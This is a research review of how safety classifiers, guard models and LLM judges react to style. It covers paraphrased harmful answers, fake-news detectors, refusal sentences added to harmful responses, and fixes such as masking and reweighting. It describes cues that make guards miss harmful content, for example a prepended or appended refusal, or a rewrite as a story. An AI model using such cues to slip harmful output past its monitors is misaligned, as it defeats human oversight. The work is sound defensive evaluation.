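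For the first three classifiers, the false positive rate also fell on the stories, by 6 to 8 points. If a classifier relies on a style cue, it should miss more harm and raise fewer false alarms when that cue becomes rarer, as these three did. Because recall and false positives both fell, a lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. Llama Guard's false positive rate instead rose from 12% to 18%.

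With only 50 harmful answers, some of these changes could be noise. HarmBench's classifier missed 6 of the originals and 18 of the stories. At most 6 answers can have gone from missed to caught, so McNemar's statistic is at least (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6, and the effect is unlikely to be chance. WildGuard missed only 5 more stories than originals. Even if those were the only 5 labels that changed, chance would make all 5 change in the same direction about 6% of the time.

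The stories may also be less harmful than the answers they came from. In the published example, a plain list of ways for terrorists to infiltrate a government agency becomes a gothic tale about "sinister forces". The methods are still there, but they are harder to find. A yes-or-no label can stay the same when severity drops, so it would be better to have people rate severity too.

Language models wrote every version, including the originals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that style affects some safety classifiers, but it doesn't test whether they classify human-written and model-written texts differently.

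### Fake news detectors that learned who wrote the fakes

The best demonstration that a classifier can learn authorship instead of its intended task comes from fake news detection. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) started with true and false articles written by people, mostly about celebrities. They had ChatGPT write a new version of each false article from its headline and description. They then trained ten detectors, using two sizes each of five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa. Half of the articles were true ones by people, a quarter fakes by people and a quarter fakes by ChatGPT.

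People wrote all the true articles in the training set, so guessing "fake" for ChatGPT's articles and "true" for people's would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Su and colleagues next had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The articles were still true, but they were now written by ChatGPT, which the training data associated with fake news. The table gives the range of accuracy across the ten detectors on celebrity news. The fix, described below, added paraphrased true articles to the training data.

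| Articles | Before the repair | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake, by ChatGPT | 98–100% | Not reported |
| Fake, by people | 56–78% | 62–84% |
| True, by people | 80–93% | Not reported |
| True, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 24–58% | 89–95% |

The detectors caught nearly all the fake articles written by ChatGPT but missed many written by people. They also flagged far more true articles as fake after ChatGPT had paraphrased them. The large version of RoBERTa, for example, flagged 19% of the true articles written by people and 76% of the paraphrased ones. It didn't rely on authorship alone, because then it would have flagged almost all the paraphrased articles, as it did ChatGPT's fake ones.

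On a smaller set of political articles used only for testing, the detectors again caught at least 99% of ChatGPT's fakes, but only 30% to 68% of those written by people. They labeled 26% to 60% of the paraphrased true articles as true.

A follow-up study makes it unlikely that ChatGPT's paraphrases were simply bad and made true stories sound false. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) changed the mix of training articles but tested on the same kinds of article. A detector trained only on people's articles told true articles from fakes almost as well when ChatGPT had written them as when people had. When a third of the fake training articles came from ChatGPT, the detector caught about 99% of ChatGPT's fakes, but its accuracy on paraphrased true articles dropped abruptly, even though the paraphrases had not changed.

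This is the second route described in the first section, where one author supplies most of one class and the classifier learns that author's habits. The follow-up also tested an imbalance that would be more dangerous in a safety monitor. When ChatGPT had paraphrased all the true training articles and people had written all the fakes, the detector caught only 4% of ChatGPT's fakes. A safety classifier would have the same imbalance if it were trained on harmful texts by people and harmless texts by the model it monitors. When ChatGPT wrote a third of the fake training articles, the detector caught 98% of ChatGPT's fakes.

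### What the repair achieved

The original study added ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles to the training data, so both the true and the fake articles included some written by people and some by ChatGPT. On celebrity news, accuracy on paraphrased true articles rose by 36 to 66 points, and all ten detectors caught more of the fake articles written by people, by 6 to 13 points. On political news, nine detectors caught more of these fakes, and the base version of RoBERTa caught slightly fewer.

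The repaired detectors may still have relied on cues other than truth. ChatGPT wrote the true articles by paraphrasing complete stories, but it made up the fake ones from a headline and a short description. A detector could learn to tell the two apart by length or level of detail, and this shortcut would also work on the test set. A fairer comparison would also have ChatGPT paraphrase fake articles written by people.

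The check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning was also inadequate. Two of the researchers rated 100 pairs of articles from each collection for readability, credibility and news style, and the paraphrases scored about as well as the originals. Su and colleagues relied on an automatic similarity score to check meaning, and it averaged 0.95 out of 1. Such a score can stay high when a paraphrase changes a name or drops a "not", and either change could make a true story false.

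The researchers tried a second fix on simpler detectors, which classified articles by measured features such as word length, punctuation and emotional words. They kept only the features that didn't differ significantly between fake articles written by people and those written by ChatGPT. On celebrity news, the share of human-written fakes that a logistic regression detected rose from 47% to 54%, but the share of ChatGPT's fakes it detected fell from 96% to 87%, and its accuracy on true articles fell from 77% to 72%. Some of the features that help distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's evidently also help distinguish true articles from fake ones.

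### Disguising fake news as mainstream reporting

The follow-up offers little support for the first route, where a classifier learns the style of harmful texts written by people and fails when a model writes differently. Detectors trained only on human-written articles did well on articles written by ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was given sensational headlines to work from and may have kept their tone.

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used a language model to rewrite true articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and fake ones in the style of CNN. The F1 scores of 13 fake-news detectors fell by 3 to 38 points. RoBERTa's score, for instance, fell by 3 points on celebrity news, 11 on political news and 30 on a third collection that included fakes from unreliable outlets.

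This looks like the first route, since sensational writing had predicted the fake label and then no longer did. However, the largest drop was for Llama 2, which Wu and colleagues had only prompted to judge the articles, so it can't have learned a shortcut from the training labels. Either it already associated a tabloid tone with falsehood, or the rewrites removed evidence it needed. The main results include no rewrite that kept the original style, so they can't rule out the second explanation.

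Fake news is an imperfect analogue of harmful text, because most harm is visible in the text itself, while falsehood often isn't. A safety classifier could learn authorship as these detectors did, but it should rely on authorship less because the text gives it better evidence of harm.

### Posts that stayed flagged

An appendix to *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test on actual harmful posts, which had a more reassuring result. Uncensored language models rewrote 200 posts from the forum 4chan that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. The tool still flagged 184 of the rewritten posts, or 92%. If it had relied mainly on the way 4chan users write, it should have missed many more.

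All 200 posts were flagged to begin with, so the test could only detect flips from harmful to harmless. Even a rewrite with no systematic effect would flip some posts that had scored just above the threshold. The test had no control rewrite to show how many of the 16 flips to expect from rewording alone. No human reviewers checked whether those 16 posts were still harmful or whether the other 184 had kept their meaning.

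It's also unclear how much the style changed. For their main dataset, Chu and colleagues told an uncensored model to imitate real people's writing as closely as possible. If they gave the same instruction here, the rewritten posts may have kept much of 4chan's slang and abuse. They only needed to know whether synthetic texts could stand in for real ones in their experiments. The result is still evidence that machine authorship doesn't affect this tool much, but it doesn't show how the tool would respond if a model put the same hatred into polite prose.

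### Rewrites that soften the harm

A rewriter can easily change the meaning along with the style. This happened in some of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, although a language model had checked the paraphrases. One original text is a demand that mentally disabled people be "secluded from society". The paraphrase is a recommendation to separate them from society for their own protection, and it raised Llama Guard's safety score from 0.26 to 0.87. The idea is still ugly, but the paraphrase adds a caring motive.

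Another paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The first sentence could be about immigrants, while the second sounds like advice on computer security, so a guard should score them differently.

The checker was Qwen 1.5 4B, the same small model that had written the paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested it on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their standard for similar meaning. When they kept only its most confident answers, this rose to 92%, but the model then found fewer than 7% of the pairs that met the standard. Automatic checks can remove the worst paraphrases with little effort, but people still need to check the rest.

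### Rewriters that refuse

Many language models won't rewrite harmful texts. Chu and colleagues asked models to perform nine harmless tasks, such as translation or polishing, on each of 1,357 harmful texts. On average, Qwen3 produced harmful output for 3.9 of the nine tasks and Llama 3 for 0.2. Some models declined the task and then offered "a more polite version", which is unsuitable here if it also removes the harmful content.

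Refusals also bias the sample, because models are more likely to refuse the worst texts. Suppose a rewriter refuses 100 of 400 harmful texts, all so explicit that the classifier would have caught them in any style. If the classifier's label flips to harmless for 60 of the remaining 300, the flip rate is 20%, but it would have been 15% with all 400. A developer should report how many texts were refused and how the classifier had scored them before the rewrite.

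Using an uncensored model avoids most refusals, but its style may differ from that of the model the classifier will monitor. People can write the versions that no suitable model will write, though this is slower.

### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

When rewriting a text, language models also make changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose in *RATE* to cancel these side effects by rewriting each text twice. They developed the method for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, but it works for any model that scores text.

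Their simplest experiment uses film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. But when GPT-4o rewrote these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if beginning with a vowel had lowered the score. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, gives the correct effect of zero.

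To apply this to a safety classifier, let s be the classifier's score for a text and y a harmful text by a person. Let M(y) be a rewrite of y in a model's style and H(M(y)) a rewrite of that version back into the person's style. The usual estimate of the effect of style is

s(M(y)) − s(y)

and the double-rewrite estimate is

s(M(y)) − s(H(M(y)))

Suppose the original text scores 2.2 on the log-odds scale, the model-style version 0.5, and the version rewritten back to the original style 1.7. The first estimate is 0.5 − 2.2 = −1.7, and the second is 0.5 − 1.7 = −1.2. They differ by 0.5 because of side effects that both rewrites share, such as corrected spelling. The developer would average the second estimate over many texts.

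Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two assumptions. One is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the rewriter deletes a dangerous detail in the first step, the detail is missing from both versions and the loss cancels. But if it tones down an insult when writing formally and restores it when writing slang, the softening depends on the style and biases the estimate. People therefore still need to check the harm, even when texts are rewritten twice.

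The second assumption is that the side effects add the same amount to the score whatever the style. This is more plausible for log-odds than for scores between 0 and 1, because a score of 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01.

The method also worked on a sentiment classifier, which is more like a safety classifier than a reward model is. Reber and colleagues measured whether review length affected the classifier, using samples in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate moved away from zero. Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice with GPT-4o cost roughly $60.

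Double rewriting can underestimate the effect of machine authorship on a classifier. A model writes both of the versions being compared, so the comparison misses the classifier's reaction to any habits that the model can't suppress. Corrected spelling, for example, is a side effect in a test of formality, but it is part of what makes a text read like a model's. The control rewrite has the same problem if a model writes it. A developer can check for this by having people write some of the control versions.

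Zhou and colleagues made a similar trade-off in the experiment on reviews and emotional comments from the first section. Llama 2 wrote both the formal and the casual versions, so the difference between them came from register, not from a model having rewritten only one of them.

### Keeping content from passing as style

Before counting flips, a developer should also confirm that the rewrites changed the style. One way is to train a style classifier on texts by people and by the model, and see whether it assigns the rewrites to the intended author. But if the people and the model wrote about different topics, the style classifier may have learned topic instead of style.

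Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, show how badly this can go. They trained RoBERTa to tell two English translations of the Bible apart and varied how many passages appeared in both translations in the training data. They measure this overlap as

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known. If the translations share no passages, the passage reveals the translation and α is 0. If they share all their passages, it reveals nothing and α is 1. With half the passages in each translation shared, α is 0.5.

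The classifier trained without shared passages was 94.9% accurate on a test that also had no shared passages. When the test used the same passages in both translations, its accuracy fell to 55.3%, barely better than guessing. It had mostly learned which passages went with which translation. The classifier trained on fully shared passages was 86% to 89% accurate at every level of overlap in the test.

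For the paraphrase test, this means training the style classifier on texts that exist in both styles and testing it on unseen pairs. The formula can also measure how closely style is tied to harm in a safety classifier's training data, with the harm label in place of S and the author in place of C. In the invented training set from the second section, where guessing from authorship was right 80% of the time, the value is 0.70, which means authorship removes 30% of the uncertainty about the label. A developer could use paraphrases to build training sets with values from 0 to 1, train a classifier on each, and test them all on data where authorship is unrelated to harm. If accuracy fell as the value approached 0, the classifiers would be relying on authorship when it predicts the label in training.

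## Adding one stylistic cue to a fixed text

A paraphrase changes many features of a text at once, possibly including how harmful it is. A narrower test keeps the original text and adds one short cue, such as a sentence of refusal or a disclaimer. In tests of about thirty guard models and LLM judges, adding a refusal made some of them miss a large share of harmful responses but barely affected others. Cues that changed only the tone had much smaller effects.

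### How the test works

1. Run the classifier on a set of harmful texts at a fixed threshold.
2. Add the cue to a copy of each text, at the start, between two sentences or at the end.
3. Add a neutral sentence of similar length to another copy, in the same place.
4. Count the flips after each addition. The flip rate for the cue minus the flip rate for the neutral sentence is the effect of the cue.
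5. If the classifier is an LLM judge, score the unchanged texts several times as well, because a judge can give different answers to the same input.

Adding one stylistic cue keeps every word of the harmful text, so a rewriter can't have softened it. This is the main advantage over paraphrasing. The method also requires very few resources and avoids the problem of models refusing to rewrite harmful text.

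Adding one cue to a fixed text measures only that cue's effect, but a model's style consists of many small habits that may matter only together. The edited text can also read oddly, as when a refusal appears in the middle of a set of instructions, and that oddness might affect a classifier's output. Models do sometimes refuse and then answer anyway, though, and the annotation guide in Rao and colleagues' WildGuard paper has a category for this.

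### Refusals in the training data

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train's developers used it to train a family of guards called GuardReasoner.

| Labels on the response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
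| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

In WildGuardMix, labeling every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right 89% of the time, compared with 61% for labeling everything harmless. Training on this data therefore strongly rewards a guard for detecting refusals.

The zero in the table partly reflects how the labels were defined. Under Rao and colleagues' guide, a response that refuses and then answers doesn't count as a refusal. GPT-4 labelled much of the data, and its prompt had it judge harmfulness only in responses that didn't refuse. A response labelled as a refusal was therefore very unlikely to be labelled harmful too. The audit counts these labels, not refusal phrases, so some of the 8,341 harmful responses may contain such phrases.

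Feng and colleagues attribute the shortcut to datasets that pair aligned models' refusals with unaligned models' harmful answers. But for WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues asked the same models for both refusals and compliant answers, so a classifier trained on it is more likely to rely on the refusal itself than on a particular model's style.

Rao and colleagues tried to teach WildGuard some of the difference between a refusal and a cautious answer. An early version mislabelled answers with warnings or caveats, so they had GPT-4 write more of them. But most of these answers respond to harmless requests. A classifier can learn from them that a warning isn't a refusal, but not that harmful instructions can follow a refusal.

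### What a refusal does to guard models

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards on the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. They used three refusal sentences based on the most common refusals in WildGuardMix. The three control sentences were an announcement that the requested information follows, a remark that the topic involves safety, and an irrelevant fact.

The measure is the share of all harmful responses that a guard flagged originally but missed after at least one of the three sentences was added. The table shows the results for sentences added at the start of the response.

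| Guard | Original recall | Newly missed with a refusal | Newly missed with a control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
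| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Adding refusals made WildGuard miss more than half of the harmful responses it had caught before (37.7 / 67.4 = 56%). One of the three refusals alone caused as many misses as all three together. Control sentences had almost no effect, so the misses were due to the refusals and not simply to adding a sentence.

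The evidence of a shortcut is weak for several other guards. For Qwen3Guard 8B, refusals and controls differ by 2.1 points, or about six responses.

The position of the refusal also matters. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, Llama Guard 3 1B caught 48.7% of the harmful responses. Adding a refusal at the end made it miss another 39.1% of all the harmful responses, four-fifths of those it had caught. WildGuard's worst result, 59.4%, also came from refusals at the end of responses in this dataset. However, Feng and colleagues report controls only for the start of responses in WildGuard's test set, so some of these larger numbers could come from adding any sentence at the end.

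Smaller guards were usually more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. In each of the three families where Feng and colleagues tested two sizes, the gap averaged 6 to 7 points across three positions and two datasets.

The two Nemotron guards are the least affected, and both were trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Feng and colleagues point out that the synthetic safe responses in Aegis 2.0 are more varied than plain refusals. Ghosh and colleagues had a model write them using several strategies, such as explaining the possible consequences, offering other help or steering the conversation to a safer topic. A guard trained on these responses has to recognise many kinds of safe answer, so detecting refusals helps it less.

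This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Aegis 2.0 also labels all its synthetic refusals safe, so its data still associates refusing with being harmless. The guards also differ in their underlying models and training, and one generates reasoning before its answer. A better test would train one version of the same guard with plain refusals and another with varied safe responses, then add the same cues to both versions' inputs.

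### Switching off part of the guard

Feng and colleagues also repaired seven of the guards without retraining them. They left out the two Nemotron guards, which had little to fix. The method, called masking, switches off a small part of the network. It adds an on-off switch to each attention head (a component that moves information between words) and to each neuron in the layers between them, then learns which switches to turn off.

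The training compares two versions of the guard. Version M keeps only the components that are switched on, and version 1 − M keeps only the others. The loss to minimise is

L = 10 · L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_size

The first term is small if M gives the right answers, including on ordinary refusals and compliant responses. The second is small if 1 − M reproduces the mistakes that the refusals caused. The third penalises switching off many components. Together, the terms confine the shortcut to a small set of components that the developer can delete. For most guards, the researchers used 300 examples of the mistake and 150 ordinary responses.

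After the repair, the average rate of new misses from refusals at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuard's test set and from 20.4% to 4.1% on Aegis 2.0's. The WildGuard classifier's own rate on the WildGuard test set fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The average rate also fell for refusals in the middle and at the end, although the training examples had refusals only at the start. On BeaverTails, which the repair did not use, the average fell from 17.0% to 4.0%.

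The average F1 for harmful responses on WildGuard's test set barely changed, at 75.3% before and 75.0% after. But Llama Guard 3 1B flagged more harmless responses. Its recall rose from 64.2% to 77.3% while its F1 fell slightly, and the reported figures imply that its false positive rate roughly doubled, from 6% to 12%. Some of its apparent improvement may therefore come from flagging more responses of every kind. For the WildGuard classifier, the same calculation gives a rise from about 2% to 3%, which seems far too small to explain its improvement.

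The results depend on which components are masked. Masking only neurons in WildGuard stopped refusals at the start of a response from causing new misses, but recall on unchanged responses fell to 30%. Masking only attention heads preserved recall but left the rate of new misses at 16%.

The repair also used the same three refusal sentences as the test, so the results show that it transfers to other positions and datasets, but not that it works for other ways of refusing.

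### How LLM judges react

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on eight automatic judges, including two guard models. They added nine cues to 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to get harmful answers from language models. Six cues were meant to make harmful replies seem safe, and three to make refusals seem dangerous.

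Some cues, such as a disclaimer or moralising, only changed the tone. Others added a claim, such as a refusal or a legitimate purpose. The table shows how often each judge switched its label from harmful to safe, as a share of the harmful replies it had originally caught. The "noise" column shows how often a judge gave inconsistent results when it scored the same text three times.

| Judge | Noise | Refusal | Claimed purpose | Most effective tone-only cue |
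| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Adding a stylistic cue barely changed most judges' verdicts. No cue changed the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b more than random variation did, and DeepSeek-Chat was so inconsistent that its changed verdicts are weak evidence of an effect. Some cues made judges stricter. When a disclaimer was added, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful replies that it had previously missed, and it still flagged all the harmful replies it had caught before.

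The flips on the two vulnerable judges were mostly consistent across repeated runs. When GPT-4o-mini scored each reply three times after a refusal was added, and the majority verdict counted, the flip rate was still 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 made nearly all its mistakes on every run. Rerunning these judges would do little to correct these errors.

The eighth judge was a keyword rule that marks a reply safe if it contains a refusal phrase. In the reported results, adding a refusal to a harmful reply never flipped this judge's verdict, although it should have under the rule as described. This discrepancy doesn't affect the other judges, but it makes the keyword rule a poor baseline.

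The effect also varied with the type of harm in the text. Adding a refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an added sentence blends in more easily with prose than with code. The refusal also flipped 39% of the verdicts on Vicuna's replies but only 8% of those on GPT-4's. This difference could be due to authorship, but the two models' replies may also differ in how explicit they are.

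With the better grading prompt, GPT-4o-mini flipped its verdict after a refusal 1.7% of the time, down from 19.9% with the general prompt. Both prompts told the judge to ignore tone, and the general one also warned that a reply may refuse and then supply the harmful details. The better prompt was shorter and asked only whether the reply contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. Because the prompts differ in several ways, the experiment doesn't show which difference reduced the flips.

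A better prompt may help less when a policy conflicts with the definition of safety the judge already applies. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found they rarely changed their verdicts to fit a conflicting definition. Instructions for something dangerous are harmful by almost any definition, so the prompt in Zhou and colleagues' test only had to keep the judge focused on the instructions, without changing its definition of safety.

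Small judges with a simple prompt can be much more fragile. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took harmful responses that three small open models had correctly flagged and added a refusal to each. This flipped 39% to 88% of the verdicts, depending on the model. The 88% figure comes from only 16 responses, because that judge had flagged just 6% of the harmful responses before the change. Adding a refusal flipped only 0.4% of the verdicts from HarmBench's classifier.

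But a classifier that passes a test with one cue may still rely on style. The same HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful answers when Eiras and colleagues rewrote them as stories.

### Comparing two responses

Developers also use judges to compare two models by asking which response is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on this task. They gave each judge a response and a copy with an apologetic refusal added at the start. The judge could choose either one or call a tie, and a tie was the right answer.

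The measure is the percentage of comparisons won by the copy with the apology minus the percentage won by the original. It was 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 83 for GPT-4o, so these judges nearly always preferred the copy with the apology. Command R Plus had almost no overall preference, at −2, and the smaller Command R preferred the original, at −49.

These numbers overstate the effect on a real comparison, because even a very weak preference can decide every case when two responses are otherwise identical. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore also compared responses from different models, adding the apology to all of one model's responses. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points, which is still enough to change which of two similar models looks safer.

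Another cue was a friendly closing offer of more help, which is probably the closest of these cues to an authorship cue, since chatbots often end this way. In the realistic comparison, it changed win rates by at most 2 points. Making responses longer had a similarly small effect. Swapping the order of the two responses caused a shift of up to 29 points, more than any of the cues did.

Larger judges weren't consistently more robust, and agreement with human raters didn't predict robustness. A panel of three judges with partly opposing biases did better than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. All 11 judges are old, so these effect sizes may not apply to current models.

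### Is a refusal style or content?

A refusal is a stock phrase, which makes it part of a text's style, but it also tells the reader that the speaker won't help. A classifier that reacts to a refusal may be responding to that meaning instead of the style.

WildGuard's results partly fit this reading. The more complete the refusal was, the more often WildGuard changed its verdict. A fragment that repeated words from a refusal without refusing anything changed no verdicts, so the effect isn't just a reaction to individual words.

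But WildGuard also separately classifies whether a response is a refusal. In 38% of the cases where an added refusal changed its verdict to harmless, its verdict on refusal didn't change. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was 81%. These guards often labeled the response harmless without labeling it a refusal, which looks more like a shortcut.

Definitions of refusal differ on whether to count a response that refuses and then complies. Rao and colleagues don't count it, and the judge prompt in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise classifies a response as compliance if it expresses concern but still gives the harmful content. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts any response that explicitly states a refusal, even if the harmful content follows. Either definition can be useful, but using the second to measure safety would count some harmful answers as refusals.

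The harm label is less ambiguous. Dangerous instructions are just as usable after a refusal as without one, so the refusal shouldn't change the label. Two annotators in Gao's study checked 80 flipped responses and concluded that all were still harmful, although in two cases the refusal had at first misled one annotator. Categories such as hate speech may be exceptions, because rejecting a statement can change what the whole text expresses.

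A refusal is therefore a shortcut for judging harmful instructions, though not a purely stylistic one. Zhou and colleagues' tone-only cues are better evidence about style, and their effect was much smaller. On average, they flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, while cues that added a claim flipped 6.2% and 5.3%. The tone-only effects exceeded the judges' noise, but no individual cue caused significantly more flips to safe than to harmful after correcting for multiple tests.

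The experiments with these two kinds of cue don't test whether a classifier fails because a model wrote the text. Language models wrote all the original responses, and the researchers changed only what surrounded them. Testing the effect of authorship would require adding several writing habits typical of a particular model to harmful texts written by people, and adding people's writing habits to harmful texts written by the model.

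## Training classifiers that rely less on style

The easiest way to make a safety classifier rely less on style is to weight the existing training texts differently. Adding texts that break the link between style and harm takes more work, as does changing the training procedure or the network. Researchers have rarely tested these methods on classifiers trained on human writing and then used to monitor a model's output. Most of the evidence comes from tests with keywords, unfamiliar datasets and deliberate word substitutions.

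### Reweighting the examples

When authorship predicts the label, a developer can weight the training texts so that the two become independent. The weight of a text with label y by author a is

w(y, a) = p(y) · p(a) / p(y, a)

where p(y) is the share of texts with that label, p(a) the share by that author, and p(y, a) the share with both. The numerator is the share the group would have if label and author were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Training then minimises a weighted average of the loss ℓ, the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction:

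L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In the invented training set from the second section, half of the texts are harmful and people wrote 60% of them.

| Group | Texts | Weight | Weighted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, by people | 4,500 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.67 | 3,000 |
| Harmful, by the model | 500 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.05 = 4.0 | 2,000 |
| Harmless, by people | 1,500 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 2.0 | 3,000 |
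| Harmless, by the model | 3,500 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.35 = 0.57 | 2,000 |

Texts written by people now account for 60% of the weight in both classes, so guessing the class from authorship is right only half the time. If a text's content alone justifies 4 to 1 odds of harm, the best prediction is an 80% chance of harm, whether a person or the model wrote it. Without the weights, the best prediction was 92% for a person's text and 36% for the model's.

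The price is noisier training. The effective sample size is

n = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 10,000² / 17,143 ≈ 5,830

so a weighted average over the 10,000 texts is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 5,830. The harmful class suffers most, falling from 5,000 texts to an effective 2,500, because 500 texts now carry 40% of its weight. A labelling mistake among those 500 counts six times as much as one among people's harmful texts. Discarding texts until each group has 500 would also balance the data, but it would leave only 2,000.

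Reweighting doesn't help when a group has no examples. Aegis 2.0, for instance, has no unsafe responses by Gemma, so the developer has to collect or generate some. Reweighting also doesn't remove any link between style and harm within one author's texts. If people's harmful texts use more slang than their harmless ones, that difference remains after reweighting. Finally, reweighting has little effect on a large network that fits every training text almost perfectly, because there is little loss left to reweight.

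No published study seems to have tested this weighting on a safety classifier. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a related method for OpenAI's moderation system. They sampled texts for labelling with weights proportional to the square root of the number of texts of each kind, so a kind that was 100 times as common got 10 times the weight. Their classifier had also learned to treat "#" as a sign of hate, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets from academic datasets. They adjusted the mix of sources and added synthetic texts, but they don't report how much either step helped. Fomin's weights for large datasets, which had a different aim, slightly lowered accuracy on unseen datasets.

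### Two kinds of paired examples

Adding the right texts can remove links that weights can't. The invented prompts below combine two registers with two intents.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casual | "how do i get into my ex's email without her noticing" | "my ex got into my email, how do i keep him out" |
| Formal | "Please explain how to access my former partner's email without her knowledge." | "My former partner accessed my email. Please explain how to prevent this." |

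The two prompts in each row share a topic, a register and much of their vocabulary but differ in intent, so training on them stops the words "email" and "ex" from predicting the label. The two prompts in each column share an intent but differ in register, so training on them stops formality from predicting the label.

Using only one kind of pair leaves the other shortcut in place. If a developer adds only casual pairs with different intents, the new examples include no formal harmful requests, so the classifier will still associate formality with safety if the rest of the data does. Adding only the two harmful prompts teaches the classifier that formal requests can be harmful, but also that questions about an ex's email always are.

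Su and colleagues added paraphrased true articles to their fake news detectors' training data, which changed the style but kept the label. Pinneri and Louizos use paraphrases without any labels. They train a guard to give all paraphrases of a text the same score, updating only a small set of added weights. Instead of the usual average of the guard's own scores, they use a target that accounts for how skewed those scores are, to make the training signal more conservative. This kind of training can make a guard more consistent without making it more accurate, because a guard that gives every version of a harmful text the same low score already meets the goal. It also assumes that all paraphrases of a text are equally harmful, but some of the ones they used weren't.

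A small amount of training data in the right style may be enough to make a classifier rely less on style. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) describes a related experiment on a language model's own refusals, which fine-tuning can weaken. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 instructions written as lists or poems, and added 50 safety examples in various styles. Only safety examples in the same style as the instructions fully preserved the model's safety for both lists and poems. Nobody has shown that so few examples would be enough for a safety classifier, but a developer could easily test it.

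### HaloGuard's paired and style-anchored data

The largest published attempt to build such data is HaloGuard, from July 2026. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers wrote a safety policy with 2,940 subcategories, 2,416 of them in the harmful policy areas, and had language models generate prompts for each one. The collection has 1,259,451 records, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts.

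Style-anchored generation works as follows.

1. The developers collect real and benchmark prompts, including the training data of WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat, and filter out poor ones.
2. For each new record, they retrieve a prompt on a similar topic and show it to the generator as a model of length, tone and vocabulary.
3. In one call, the generator writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin in the same register.
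4. A second rewrite makes some of the records sound less like a language model.

The developers also correct for length, because models tend to write longer prompts than requested. Since both twins have the same style, neither the anchor's register nor any remaining pattern in the generator's writing should predict the label.

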